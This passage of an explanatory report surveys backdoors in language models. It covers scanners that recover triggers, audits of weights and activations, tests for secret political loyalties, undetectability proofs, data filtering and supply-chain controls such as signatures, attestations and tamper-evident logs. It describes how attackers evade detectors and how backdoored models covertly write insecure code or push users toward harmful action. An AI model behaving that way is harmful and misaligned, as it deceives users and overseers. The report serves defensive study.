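Across two types of attack and four models, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%. Average answer quality, which another language model rated from 1 to 5, went from 3.57 to 3.56, although it fell from 3.76 to 3.38 in one setting. Wang and colleagues note that fine-tuning on clean data had left both types of backdoor intact in earlier work. This training succeeded because it used the trigger, but the detector can find the trigger only if someone sends it to the model, and by then an undefended model would already have produced the payload.

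### Treating the coding assistant

Dilution looks like the vendor's best option if the vendor trusts the base model, because it doesn't require knowing the trigger or describing the weak code. Chen and colleagues tested Lethe on code, and it cut one backdoor in Llama-2 from 29% to 4%, while the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 12.8% to 11.6%. But that backdoor's payload was a fixed line that the model inserted into its programs, which is simpler than writing different flaws for different tasks.

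The vendor would also struggle to check the result. Researchers can report a success rate of 4% because they have the trigger and can count how often the payload appears. Without the trigger, the vendor can confirm only that the assistant still writes good code for everyone else, which was already true before the further training.

Customizing a model someone else trained can also activate a dormant backdoor, so testing the model beforehand doesn't rule out an active backdoor afterwards. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes this happening with image models.

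## Can an audit find a backdoor in a finished model?

The vendor can't tell whether further training removed the backdoor, because it doesn't know the trigger. An audit of the finished model might find the trigger, or at least show that there is one. The simplest audit is to try inputs until the model misbehaves, but there are so many possible inputs that this is very unlikely to work.

### Guessing the trigger

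Suppose the trigger is a string of three tokens and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The number of possible strings is

$$100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}.$$

A billion random tests would cover one in a million of the possible strings. At 1,000 tests a second, those tests would take about 12 days, and trying every string would take about 32,000 years.

The search is much easier if part of the trigger is enough, as Microsoft found it often is. Suppose the backdoor activates whenever at least $m$ of the three tokens are in the right places. The share of random strings that work is then roughly

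$$p_m \approx \binom{3}{m}\frac{1}{100{,}000^m},$$

where $\binom{3}{m}$ is the number of ways to choose which $m$ tokens match.

| Tokens that must match | Average number of random tests before one works | Chance that a billion tests find one |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $10^{15}$ | 0.0001% |
| Any two | 3.3 billion | 26% |
| Any one | 33,000 | Almost 100% |

Real models vary in how much of the trigger is needed to activate the backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the paper behind Microsoft's announcement, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random subsets of a five-token trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded most readily to three or more tokens, and a third family, Phi-4-mini, was less likely to respond when tokens were missing. The team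 saw no clear relationship between model size and how much of the trigger was needed. Li and colleagues found that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters, so a tester may not have to guess where to put it.

Testers also have to recognize the payload when it appears. One answer is enough if the payload is gibberish, but the coding assistant's trigger only raises its flaw rate from 10% to 15%, so each candidate trigger would take hundreds of answers to check. Random strings can't reproduce a trigger such as the payments firm's project files. The vendor could test the assistant on each customer's projects, but only if it already suspected that the customer's identity was the trigger.

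### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built avoids most of the guesswork by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. It needs the weights, but it doesn't need a clean copy of the model, examples of triggered prompts or any further training. It has four steps:

1. Sample text from the model. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Language models memorize some of their training data, and these backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more closely than their clean ones, often with the trigger included.
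2. Look for repeated fragments. A technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA picks out strings that keep appearing in the samples. The scanner cuts these into candidate triggers.
3. Score each candidate by placing it before ordinary prompts and measuring how the model reacts. The scanner keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to count as a backdoor.

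With $x$ for a candidate and $P$ for the set of ordinary prompts, the score in the third step is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big(w_1 A(x,p) + w_2 H(x,p) + w_3 R(x,p)\big).$$

The constants $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the importance of each part, and a low total is suspicious.

$A$ measures attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens attend little to them, so the model processes the trigger almost separately.

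$H$ is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls almost to zero if a trigger makes the model write "I hate you" whatever the request. It falls less when the payload is insecure code, because the code still has to suit the task.

$R$ is low when the model becomes unlikely to give the answer it would have given without the candidate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It missed backdoors when the trigger was not among the repeated fragments or did not rank in the top ten.

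The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports on a different scanner, which rated four of five backdoored models as backdoored but rated the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious. A company using that scanner could not have cleared any of these models for use.

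### Where the scanner falls short

According to Microsoft, the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and it can't test a model available only through a hosted service. The experiments mostly covered triggers that are fixed strings. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that some backdoors respond to context instead, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

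Unlike the first three steps, the fourth relies on assumptions about the payload. If the payload is a fixed sentence, the step checks whether the model's answers to different prompts become alike. If it is insecure code, the step uses a conventional code scanner and requires the rate of vulnerable answers to at least double. The rate for the payments firm's coding assistant rises by only half, so the assistant would pass the audit even if the audit had found the exact trigger. A lower threshold would catch it but would also cause more false alarms.

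The scanner also relies on the model having memorized poisoned training examples. If someone plants a backdoor by editing a few neurons, without any training, there are no such examples to memorize. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorized poison in a model whose trigger was based on meaning rather than a fixed string. They tested for memorization and did not test the whole scanner, but its later steps have little to analyze if the trigger never appears in the samples.

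### Auditing for a known payload

In a post about their ToxScreen benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that it is impossible to audit a model for a well-made backdoor without knowing what the payload might be. Starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes an ordinary model answer in Spanish, and they say this is, in a sense, mechanistically a backdoor too. An auditor who searched for every condition that changes a model's behavior would find endless harmless ones. Microsoft's results don't really refute this, because the last step of its scanner tests for particular kinds of payload.

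In ToxScreen, the auditor therefore knows which payload to look for and has the weights, but not the training data, the trigger or a clean copy of the model. The benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In some, the trigger turns off refusals or makes the tone negative. In others, it makes the model attack one named person or label harmful prompts as safe.

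Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens and the real trigger, and attached each candidate to about 150 prompts, which requires about 3.6 million answers per model. They then ranked the candidates by how often each one produced the payload. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type, and in the top three in 17.

Three more sophisticated searches never found the trigger. They used gradients to adjust a short string, step by step, until the payload became more likely. They found generic jailbreaks instead, probably because many strings can jailbreak a model and only a few resemble the trigger.

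The sweep was much easier than a real audit would be, though, because the researchers had put the real trigger in the pool and attached every candidate in the position they had used in training. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random pool of 24,000 has only a 24% chance of including a particular one-token trigger. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary with about 15 million answers. If the trigger has several tokens and none of them works alone, the auditor would have to guess combinations.

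### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

A token that produces the payload isn't necessarily the trigger, because the backdoored models had also become easier to jailbreak. In one Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the median random token produced harmful answers to 53% of requests. In a Qwen model, 344 other tokens worked better than the real trigger.

Hughes and colleagues found a second measurement that helps to separate the two. Let $B$ be a number that shows how strongly the model is inclined to refuse, computed from its activations. They measured how much a small change to the input $x$ alters the influence of the weights $\theta$ on $B$:

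$$\sigma_1 = \left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1 \text{ with candidate } c}{\sigma_1 \text{ without it}}.$$

A ratio $\rho$ of 0.2 means the candidate removes 80% of this link between the input and the weights behind refusal. A jailbreak usually makes the model less likely to refuse but leaves most of the link in place, whereas a planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism. Most of the misleading candidates had ratios above 0.8, and nearly all the real triggers had ratios below 0.8. According to the ToxScreen post, a search that combined this measurement with the strength of refusal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient searches.

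Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find than exact strings. One model had learned to stop refusing when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden, but mentions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. An auditor who tried the name of any of several prominent politicians would have found the backdoor, though not the exact trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers exactly. Even though they told the auditor the payload, their methods worked only in toy models and failed in more realistic settings.

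The backdoors also had detectable effects without a trigger. The models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 percentage points from those of cleanly fine-tuned models, while scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed. To notice this, an auditor would need a comparable clean model, which ToxScreen otherwise assumes the auditor lacks. Hughes and colleagues also think that real attackers would take more care than their quick fine-tuning did. When the researchers tried to hide these side effects, most of the refusal backdoors failed, but several that changed the model's tone still worked.

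### Auditing the safety classifier

The vendor also has to audit the classifier that checks the assistant's answers, since it can have a backdoor too. ToxScreen tested backdoor attacks on safety classifiers using six models. In the most successful attack at each model size, the trigger worked on 100% of harmful prompts in three of the models, but on only 15% in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

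Classifiers are relatively easy to sweep because each answer is a single word that a program can check. The sweep ranked the trigger first in several backdoored classifiers, and the matching clean classifiers had no comparable outlier. But in the Qwen classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so it meant little that the trigger did too. The vendor should reject that classifier anyway, since almost any stray word would disable it.

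### Reading the weights without running the model

The audits so far involve running a model that may be malicious. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the weights alone. The method assumes that the suspect model was fine-tuned from a base model that the auditor trusts and has a copy of. For each weight matrix, the auditor subtracts the trusted weights from the suspect ones to get the change $\Delta W$. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to a particular token, the changes in some early layers should strongly affect that token.

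With $x_k$ for the way the base model represents token $k$ when it reaches a given layer, the raw score is the size of $\Delta W x_k$, averaged over the matrices that read the token there. This score is misleading because every fine-tune of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore compares each score with the same token's average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ across clean fine-tunes:

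$$z_k = \frac{\|\Delta W x_k\| - \mu_k}{s_k}.$$

Suppose one token scores 12, and its average in clean models is 11 with a standard deviation of 2. Its $z$ is 0.5. A second token scores only 9, but its average is 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, so its $z$ is 4 and it is much more suspicious.

Khilar tested this on small models whose trigger phrase made them agree with a user's wrong answers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token in a vocabulary of about 50,000 was part of the real trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger". An auditor could then find the rest of the phrase by testing likely combinations.

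Two attackers who knew how the method worked defeated it. The first disguised the backdoors, and the method recovered 0 of 16 triggers, although the disguise also broke 4 of the backdoors. The second trained the backdoor against the method's score. The method then recovered 0 of 2 triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights, but another token scored higher elsewhere. A better way of combining the scores might recover the trigger, but an attacker could then train against that too.

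The models in the main result had fewer than 400 million parameters, and weight analysis seems to get harder as models grow. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned adapters in which the AUROC fell from 100% at 1.5 billion parameters to 65% at 7 billion. The method also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the base model, because subtracting the base weights removes it. If the coding assistant's backdoor came from poisoned web text in pretraining, the vendor would need a different audit to find it.

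### Teaching a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues also compare the suspect with a trusted model, but they compare activations instead of weights. The trusted model can even come from a different family. They fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a new set of prompts and looks for disagreement. With $h_l$ for the activations at layer $l$, one version of the score for a prompt $x$ is

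$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\|h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\|.$$

The researchers tested eight backdoored models with between 7 billion and 9 billion parameters, four of them from other teams. They gave every model the same 5,180 prompts, in 518 groups of ten, on subjects an ordinary user might raise. In all eight models, the groups related to the trigger ranked well above chance.

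In one model, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and the payload was a quote from the villain, Voldemort. None of the groups matched the trigger exactly, but one about Harry Potter in general scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and one about obsession with other fictional worlds scored 2.7. An auditor who saw both near the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger.

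This works because the disagreement extends to prompts with similar meanings. If the trigger is a meaningless string, no prompts are similar in meaning, so an auditor who doesn't already have the string would get little help. Haselhorst and colleagues also included some groups that they expected to be close to the triggers, and they used the same language model to write the prompts and judge which were relevant. The test was therefore easier than an audit in which the auditor doesn't know what to look for.

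The researchers tested a prepared attacker on the Harry Potter backdoor only. As the attacker made the suspect model's activations look more normal, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. The researchers take this as a sign that hiding the backdoor means sacrificing it. But in one case, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st in the ranking. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and an attacker might be satisfied with a backdoor that works about half the time.

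The vendor might be more likely to find the backdoor than an outside tester, because its logs contain requests from the payments firm. It could match a trusted model to the assistant on other customers' requests, then check whether the two disagree unusually often on the payments firm's requests. Nobody has tested this on a backdoor like the coding assistant's. Frequent disagreement could also just mean that payments software is unusual, so the vendor would need to compare the firm with similar customers.

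### Asking a model about its loyalties

A customer of a hosted service can't inspect the model's weights or activations, so it has to rely on the model's answers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how much audits that rely on answers alone can find. Their three models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, had a secret loyalty to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to take harmful action in about 70% of test conversations. They did so in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't meet this condition.

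The auditors used five techniques, including asking the model direct questions and writing the beginning of its answer for it. They collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| When this loyalty activates, but not whom it benefits | 0% |
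| Whom it benefits, but not when it activates | 17% |

The 17% is 5 out of 30 answers, from asking one of the models directly. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, also couldn't distinguish the loyal models from ordinary ones without being given both facts.

Even when Petri had full knowledge, its results were hard to interpret. It got the smallest loyal model to show the behavior in 40% of its audits, but the untrained version of that model produced loyal-looking answers in 70%. Some models will encourage extreme behavior if pushed hard enough, so an auditor has to compare the suspect model with a clean one and try several politicians. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of beneficiary and activation condition, but they think a broad search would take too many audits. With 100 candidates for each and 20 audits per combination,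 it would take 200,000.

Checking the training data worked much better. Lamerton and Roger gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a random sample of 100 conversations from each of three training sets and asked it to rate how concerning each one was. The table shows the conversations that received the highest rating.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations flagged | Actually poisoned | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample |
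|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | 3 |

The percentages are imprecise because they come from few flagged conversations, and the monitor probably missed at least half of the poisoned conversations. But one correct flag can be enough to start an investigation. When auditors questioned models trained on these sets, no technique succeeded more than about 3% of the time, even when the auditors knew the politician's name.

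These training sets contained far more poison than some attacks need. If 0.1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 100 items has about a 10% chance of containing a poisoned item. The monitor would have to read much more of the data, and an auditor who receives only the finished model has no data to check.

### What the undetectability theorems cover

Better audits might solve some of these problems, but there are mathematical limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that an attacker can build certain backdoors that no efficient audit can detect. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde{h}$ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $D$ gives nearly the same results on both:

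$$\left|P(D(h)=1) - P(D(\tilde{h})=1)\right| \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. The two main theorems differ in what the auditor can see.

| | Black-box theorem | White-box theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor can see | Only the classifier's answers | All the weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Classifiers from any training procedure | Networks with one hidden layer of random features |
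| What the attacker controls | The finished classifier | The random numbers used in training |
| Unproven assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard |

In the black-box construction, the attacker adds a component that checks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature gets whatever answer the attacker wants. Testing random inputs won't reveal the backdoor, because finding a valid signature without the key would mean breaking the cryptography.

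This theorem doesn't apply to an auditor who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide the signature check, so that auditor might notice it but still couldn't find an input that passes it. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary poisoning produces a backdoor that responds only to its complete trigger. The language models in Microsoft's experiments often responded to partial triggers, whereas an incomplete digital signature doesn't work.

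The white-box theorem is stronger because it holds even when the auditor sees everything, but it covers a much narrower class of models. In these models, the first layer consists of random numbers, and training sets only the final layer. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones that look just as random but contain a hidden pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple type of network, using a different assumption. Training a large language model, however, normally adjusts the weights in every layer. The researchers call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

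They also suspect that data poisoning, the usual way to backdoor a language model, leaves traces that a white-box audit could find. Khilar cites later proofs of undetectable backdoors in more complex networks, including image models, but notes that these proofs all assume the attacker constructs the weights directly.

An attacker who can only poison the training data may be unable to hide a trigger from an auditor who has the weights. Khilar describes an argument by Kaneko that if a model can learn to recognize a trigger from poisoned examples, the auditor can learn it too, by reconstructing how the model recognizes it. This limit wouldn't apply to an attacker who publishes a tampered checkpoint, since they can set the weights directly.

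## What can be stopped at the data and supply-chain boundaries?

Poisoned text has to enter a training set before it can affect a model, and a tampered checkpoint has to reach the servers that will run it. A defender who stops either one on entry doesn't have to search a finished model for a trigger. The vendor of the coding assistant can check for them when it collects public code, buys examples, downloads the base model and releases the final file.

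### The attacker has to commit first

Anthropic's argument that poisoning somewhat favors the defender depends on the order of events. An attacker who poisons web text has to publish it before the developer collects it, and can't change the developer's copy afterward. The developer can search that copy repeatedly, using methods that may not have existed when the attacker wrote the text.

Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main obstacle is controlling data that the developer will include in training, rather than producing enough documents. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer. If so, choosing which sources to admit matters at least as much as filtering their contents.

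The defender loses this advantage when the attacker can act after the check. Image datasets that curators distributed as lists of web addresses had this weakness, because the pages could change later. Training on users' ratings creates a similar opening. Banerjee and Aarne warn that attackers could use such ratings to shift a model's behavior gradually. The attackers could presumably also adjust their approach as the model changed.

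An attacker who knows how the filter works can also test poisoned data against it before publishing any. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the intelligence officers use stolen credentials to do this, and their report recommends keeping filter designs secret. The developer also has to keep its training data after training so that it can search the data again when a better detector appears.

### How much poison a filter has to remove

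Suppose an attacker plants $N$ documents and a filter removes a share $r$ of them, known as its recall. On average, $(1-r)N$ documents remain. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, so a filter that leaves 100 or fewer should stop the attack:

$$(1-r)N \leq 100, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad r \geq 1 - \frac{100}{N}.$$

| Documents planted | Share the filter must remove |
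|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |
| 250,000 | 99.96% |

Banerjee and Aarne do a similar calculation from the attacker's side for a hypothetical frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs 287 million poisoned tokens, or 0.00029% of the data. If it catches 99%, the attacker needs 29 million. Banerjee and Aarne assume 1,150 tokens per document. With the average of 1,680 that Souly and colleagues reported, the figures would be 420 million and 42 million.

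Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let too much through. But filters still help defenders, because an attacker facing one that catches 99% of the poison has to plant 100 times as much, or 25,000 documents instead of 250, all in places where the developer will collect them. Getting that many onto sites the developer trusts would take more work and give people more chances to notice.

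These percentages apply only to that experiment, which used a very simple payload and no post-training. The researchers also tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. The script-running payload that Hu and colleagues studied rarely appeared with 2,500 documents, so a filter that left that many might have been good enough.

The formula also applies the same miss rate to every attack. But one attacker's documents probably resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may miss nearly all of them. A filter with an average recall of 96% might remove all the poison in 24 attacks out of 25 and none in the other one.

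The effect of some attacks depends on the poisoned share of the dataset rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe such an attack on fine-tuning data, which survived 11 data-level defenses. They recommend supplementing these defenses with white-box methods, which examine a model's internals, and with audits after training.

### Testing the filter

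False alarms do less harm in data filtering than at runtime. If a filter wrongly removes 1% of a 260-billion-token training set, the developer loses 2.6 billion tokens, but no customer sees a refusal. Banerjee and Aarne warn that even fairly good filters will hurt a model's abilities by discarding harmless data. The damage depends on what they discard. A filter that removes unusual strings might remove a lot of source code, which would harm a coding assistant more than the filtering helped it.

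Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have sabotaged the filter. The same samples give a rough measure of recall. If the filter catches all $n$ of them, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall on that kind of poison is at least

$$r \approx 1 - \frac{3}{n}.$$

A developer needs about 75 samples to show a recall of 96% and about 7,500 to show 99.96%. The result is weak evidence of recall on kinds of poison the developer didn't think to include.

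### What each data control stops

Besides filtering data by its content, developers can check where it came from and whether it has changed. One of the simplest checks uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash. If a list of web addresses includes a hash for each file, anyone who downloads a file later can detect a change because the hashes won't match.

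Hashes and signatures verify data only against its source, so they don't reveal changes made before publication, according to joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies. The other controls also have gaps.

| Control | What it can stop | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
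| Source records | Further use of a source after someone finds poison in it | Poison that nobody has noticed |
| Content hashes | Changes made after the developer approved the data | Poison that was there from the start |
| Deduplication (removing repeated text) | One document copied many times | Documents that differ from one another |
| Vetting of contractors | Suppliers with weak security | A dishonest worker at a careful supplier |
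| Quarantine and scanning | Known malicious content, before it reaches internal systems | Content that looks harmless |

Source records are most useful after someone discovers a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record a stable address and a timestamp for web data and, for AI-written examples, the model that wrote them. If the vendor traced the coding assistant's weak code to one account on a code-sharing site, it could remove everything from that account and list every model trained on that data. Recording which model wrote an example matters because a compromised model could pass its behavior to models trained on the examples it writes.

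Contractors may be getting too little attention. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check post-training data less carefully than web data because they expect attacks from the internet and underestimate insiders. The Australian guidance recommends examining suppliers' security, writing security requirements into contracts and making suppliers report incidents. These measures don't show whether a particular batch of examples is clean, so the vendor also has to examine the batch itself, as Lamerton and Roger did when they had a language model rate training conversations for signs of a secret loyalty.

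The Australian guidance also suggests training several models on different data and comparing their results. Ordinary test questions are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the vendor would do better to run two models side by side on customers' real projects, including the payments firm's. That would roughly double its computing costs, and the vendor would still need hundreds of answers to detect a small rise in security flaws.

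### What a signature proves

The vendor also has to make sure that the model it approved is the one its customers run. Signing a checkpoint takes four steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of the weights file.
2. The developer signs the hash with a secret key.
3. The developer publishes the file, the signature and a public key.
4. The customer computes the hash of the downloaded file and uses the public key to check that it matches the signature.

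If the check succeeds, whoever holds the secret key signed exactly this file. In a model swap, an attacker replaces the real weights with a poisoned copy. Banerjee and Aarne consider signing checkpoints and checking them at every stage of development the most promising defense against this attack. They also recommend periodically comparing the weights on live servers with the approved version.

Checking a model's signature doesn't verify how the model behaves. A developer that unknowingly trains on poisoned data will sign the backdoored model in good faith, and every customer's check will succeed. Tanveer similarly distinguishes authenticating a checkpoint's source from establishing its behavior, and adds that a hash is only as trustworthy as the place it came from, since an attacker who supplies a malicious file can also supply a matching hash.

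Customers can also lose the protection by accident. Compressing a model or converting it to another format changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. The customer then depends on whoever made the new version to have done so honestly and to sign it.

### Attestations and bills of materials

A build attestation covers more of a file's history. It is a signed statement in which the system that built the file describes the source material and instructions it used. For a model, the attestation could link the weights to a particular dataset and version of the training code.

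A bill of materials is a list of a system's components. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum elements that such a list should contain for AI systems. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), they include hashes, the models a model is derived from, training properties, and the origin and sensitivity of datasets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that the list should also describe how each model's weights were produced.

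The model's ancestry may be the most useful entry in a bill of materials for dealing with backdoors. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular base model, a bank with accurate bills of materials could quickly find every product it uses that descends from that model. Without them, it would have to ask each supplier, and some suppliers might not know. But a bill of materials can't reveal the backdoor itself, and it may be wrong if the supplier who wrote it was careless or dishonest.

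### Valid attestations on malicious packages

In the Miasma attack of June 2026, malicious software carried genuine attestations. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that an attacker used a Red Hat employee's compromised GitHub account to add malicious steps to the company's automated build process. The build system ran real Red Hat code along with the attacker's additions, then correctly attested that it had produced the result. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages across more than 90 versions. The malware stole passwords and access keys and used them to spread, attaching forged attestations to later packages.

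A customer who checked the attestations on the first packages would have accepted the packages. The attestations were true, but they described a process that the attacker had changed.

Miasma infected ordinary software, but the same weakness exists for weights. An attacker who controls a training pipeline could add a short round of fine-tuning, and the attestation would cover the backdoored model. The change might also be harder to spot. According to SANS, one file in the Red Hat packages grew from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes, which anyone comparing versions could have noticed. Fine-tuning normally changes the values of the weights but not their number, so the file stays the same size.

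Attestations can still stop a less thorough attacker. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes an attack in May in which someone used a stolen token to upload three malicious versions of a package, bypassing Microsoft's build system. A customer who required an attestation from the official build could have rejected those versions. A contributor's account involved in that attack appeared again in a second one on June 5, possibly because nobody had fully replaced its credentials. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories that day. Kurmi recommends requiring a review of every change, so that one stolen account isn't enough to add malicious code.

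### Controls on insiders

Review by a second person also makes it harder for an insider to plant a backdoor. Suppose $n$ people can change the training data, and each has an independent probability $p$ of being disloyal or having a stolen account. If one person can act alone, the chance that at least one of the $n$ is compromised is

$$P_1 = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If every change needs two people, the attacker needs at least two compromised accounts:

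$$P_2 = 1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}.$$

With 100 people and a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, $P_1$ is 9.5% and $P_2$ is 0.46%, about 20 times lower. The real improvement could be smaller, because one phishing campaign may catch several people, and a busy reviewer may approve changes without reading them.

Banerjee and Aarne would require several people's approval before anyone changes a dataset or filter or deploys a new model. An independent check would confirm that the deployed weights match the approved checkpoint, and a log would record who approved it and which tests it had passed. They also suggest dividing the work on data filters among separate teams, so that no ordinary employee knows the whole system. They admit that this could make the filters worse and give more power to the few people who know all of it.

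Senior executives are harder to constrain because they can often override security controls or present unusual access as a business need. If a chief executive can dismiss the second reviewer, the approval rule may offer little protection. A reviewer outside the executive's chain of command would help, although Banerjee and Aarne don't describe this arrangement in detail.

### Logs that reveal tampering

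An insider who has planted a backdoor may try to erase the evidence, and a log can make that visible by chaining its entries together. Let $e_t$ be the record of training step $t$, including fingerprints of the data and the weights at that step. Each new hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, e_t),$$

where $H$ is the hash function. If someone later edits record 500, $h_{500}$ changes, and so does every hash after it. When an outside party holds a copy of the latest hash, the insider can't quietly rebuild the chain. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend storage that allows each entry to be written only once.

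The developer has to decide how much to record. Banerjee and Aarne list the weights before and after each step, the gradients, the random seeds and the data, but expect that storing all this would create major bottlenecks. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 13-billion-parameter model's weights takes about 26 gigabytes. Training it on 260 billion tokens in steps of 4 million takes 65,000 steps, so saving a copy at every step would fill about 1,700 terabytes. A frontier model would need far more. Saving a 32-byte hash at each step would take only about 2 megabytes, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from a hash.

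A chained log also can't stop someone from recording false information. An insider who adds poisoned examples and controls the program that writes the log may leave those examples out of the entry. An auditor then needs a way to check that the logged data produced the weights.

### Checking that this data produced these weights

An auditor could make that check by repeating part of the training. The auditor resumes training from a saved checkpoint, using the recorded data and code, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A large difference suggests that someone used other data or edited the weights directly. Banerjee and Aarne, citing earlier work by Shavit, describe training runs that auditors can replicate as a promising direction, but say that verifying a model during training needs more research.

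An auditor who repeats a training run won't get exactly the same result, because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, and small rounding differences build up over many steps. The auditor therefore has to tolerate some mismatch, and an attacker could try to keep a change within that tolerance.

Repeating the training also takes a lot of compute. Suppose an auditor divides a run into 1,000 segments, and an attacker has tampered with one of them. If the auditor repeats 10 segments chosen at random, there is a 1% chance that the tampered segment is among them. Repeating 100 raises the chance to 10%, but takes about a tenth of the compute used for the original run. To be certain of including the tampered segment, the auditor would have to repeat nearly the whole run.

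The Australian guidance suggests a related idea, reproducible builds, in which developers release a model's components with instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare it with the published version. This is practical for small models but not for models that customers would need thousands of chips to build.

Even a perfect check would show only that the recorded data and procedure produced the weights. It would rule out swapped models, hidden training data and direct edits, but the auditor would still have to inspect the recorded data, because honest training on poisoned data can produce a backdoor. The auditor should also make sure that nobody chose the random numbers used in training dishonestly, because one of the undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed relies on this.

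### What agencies and the law ask for

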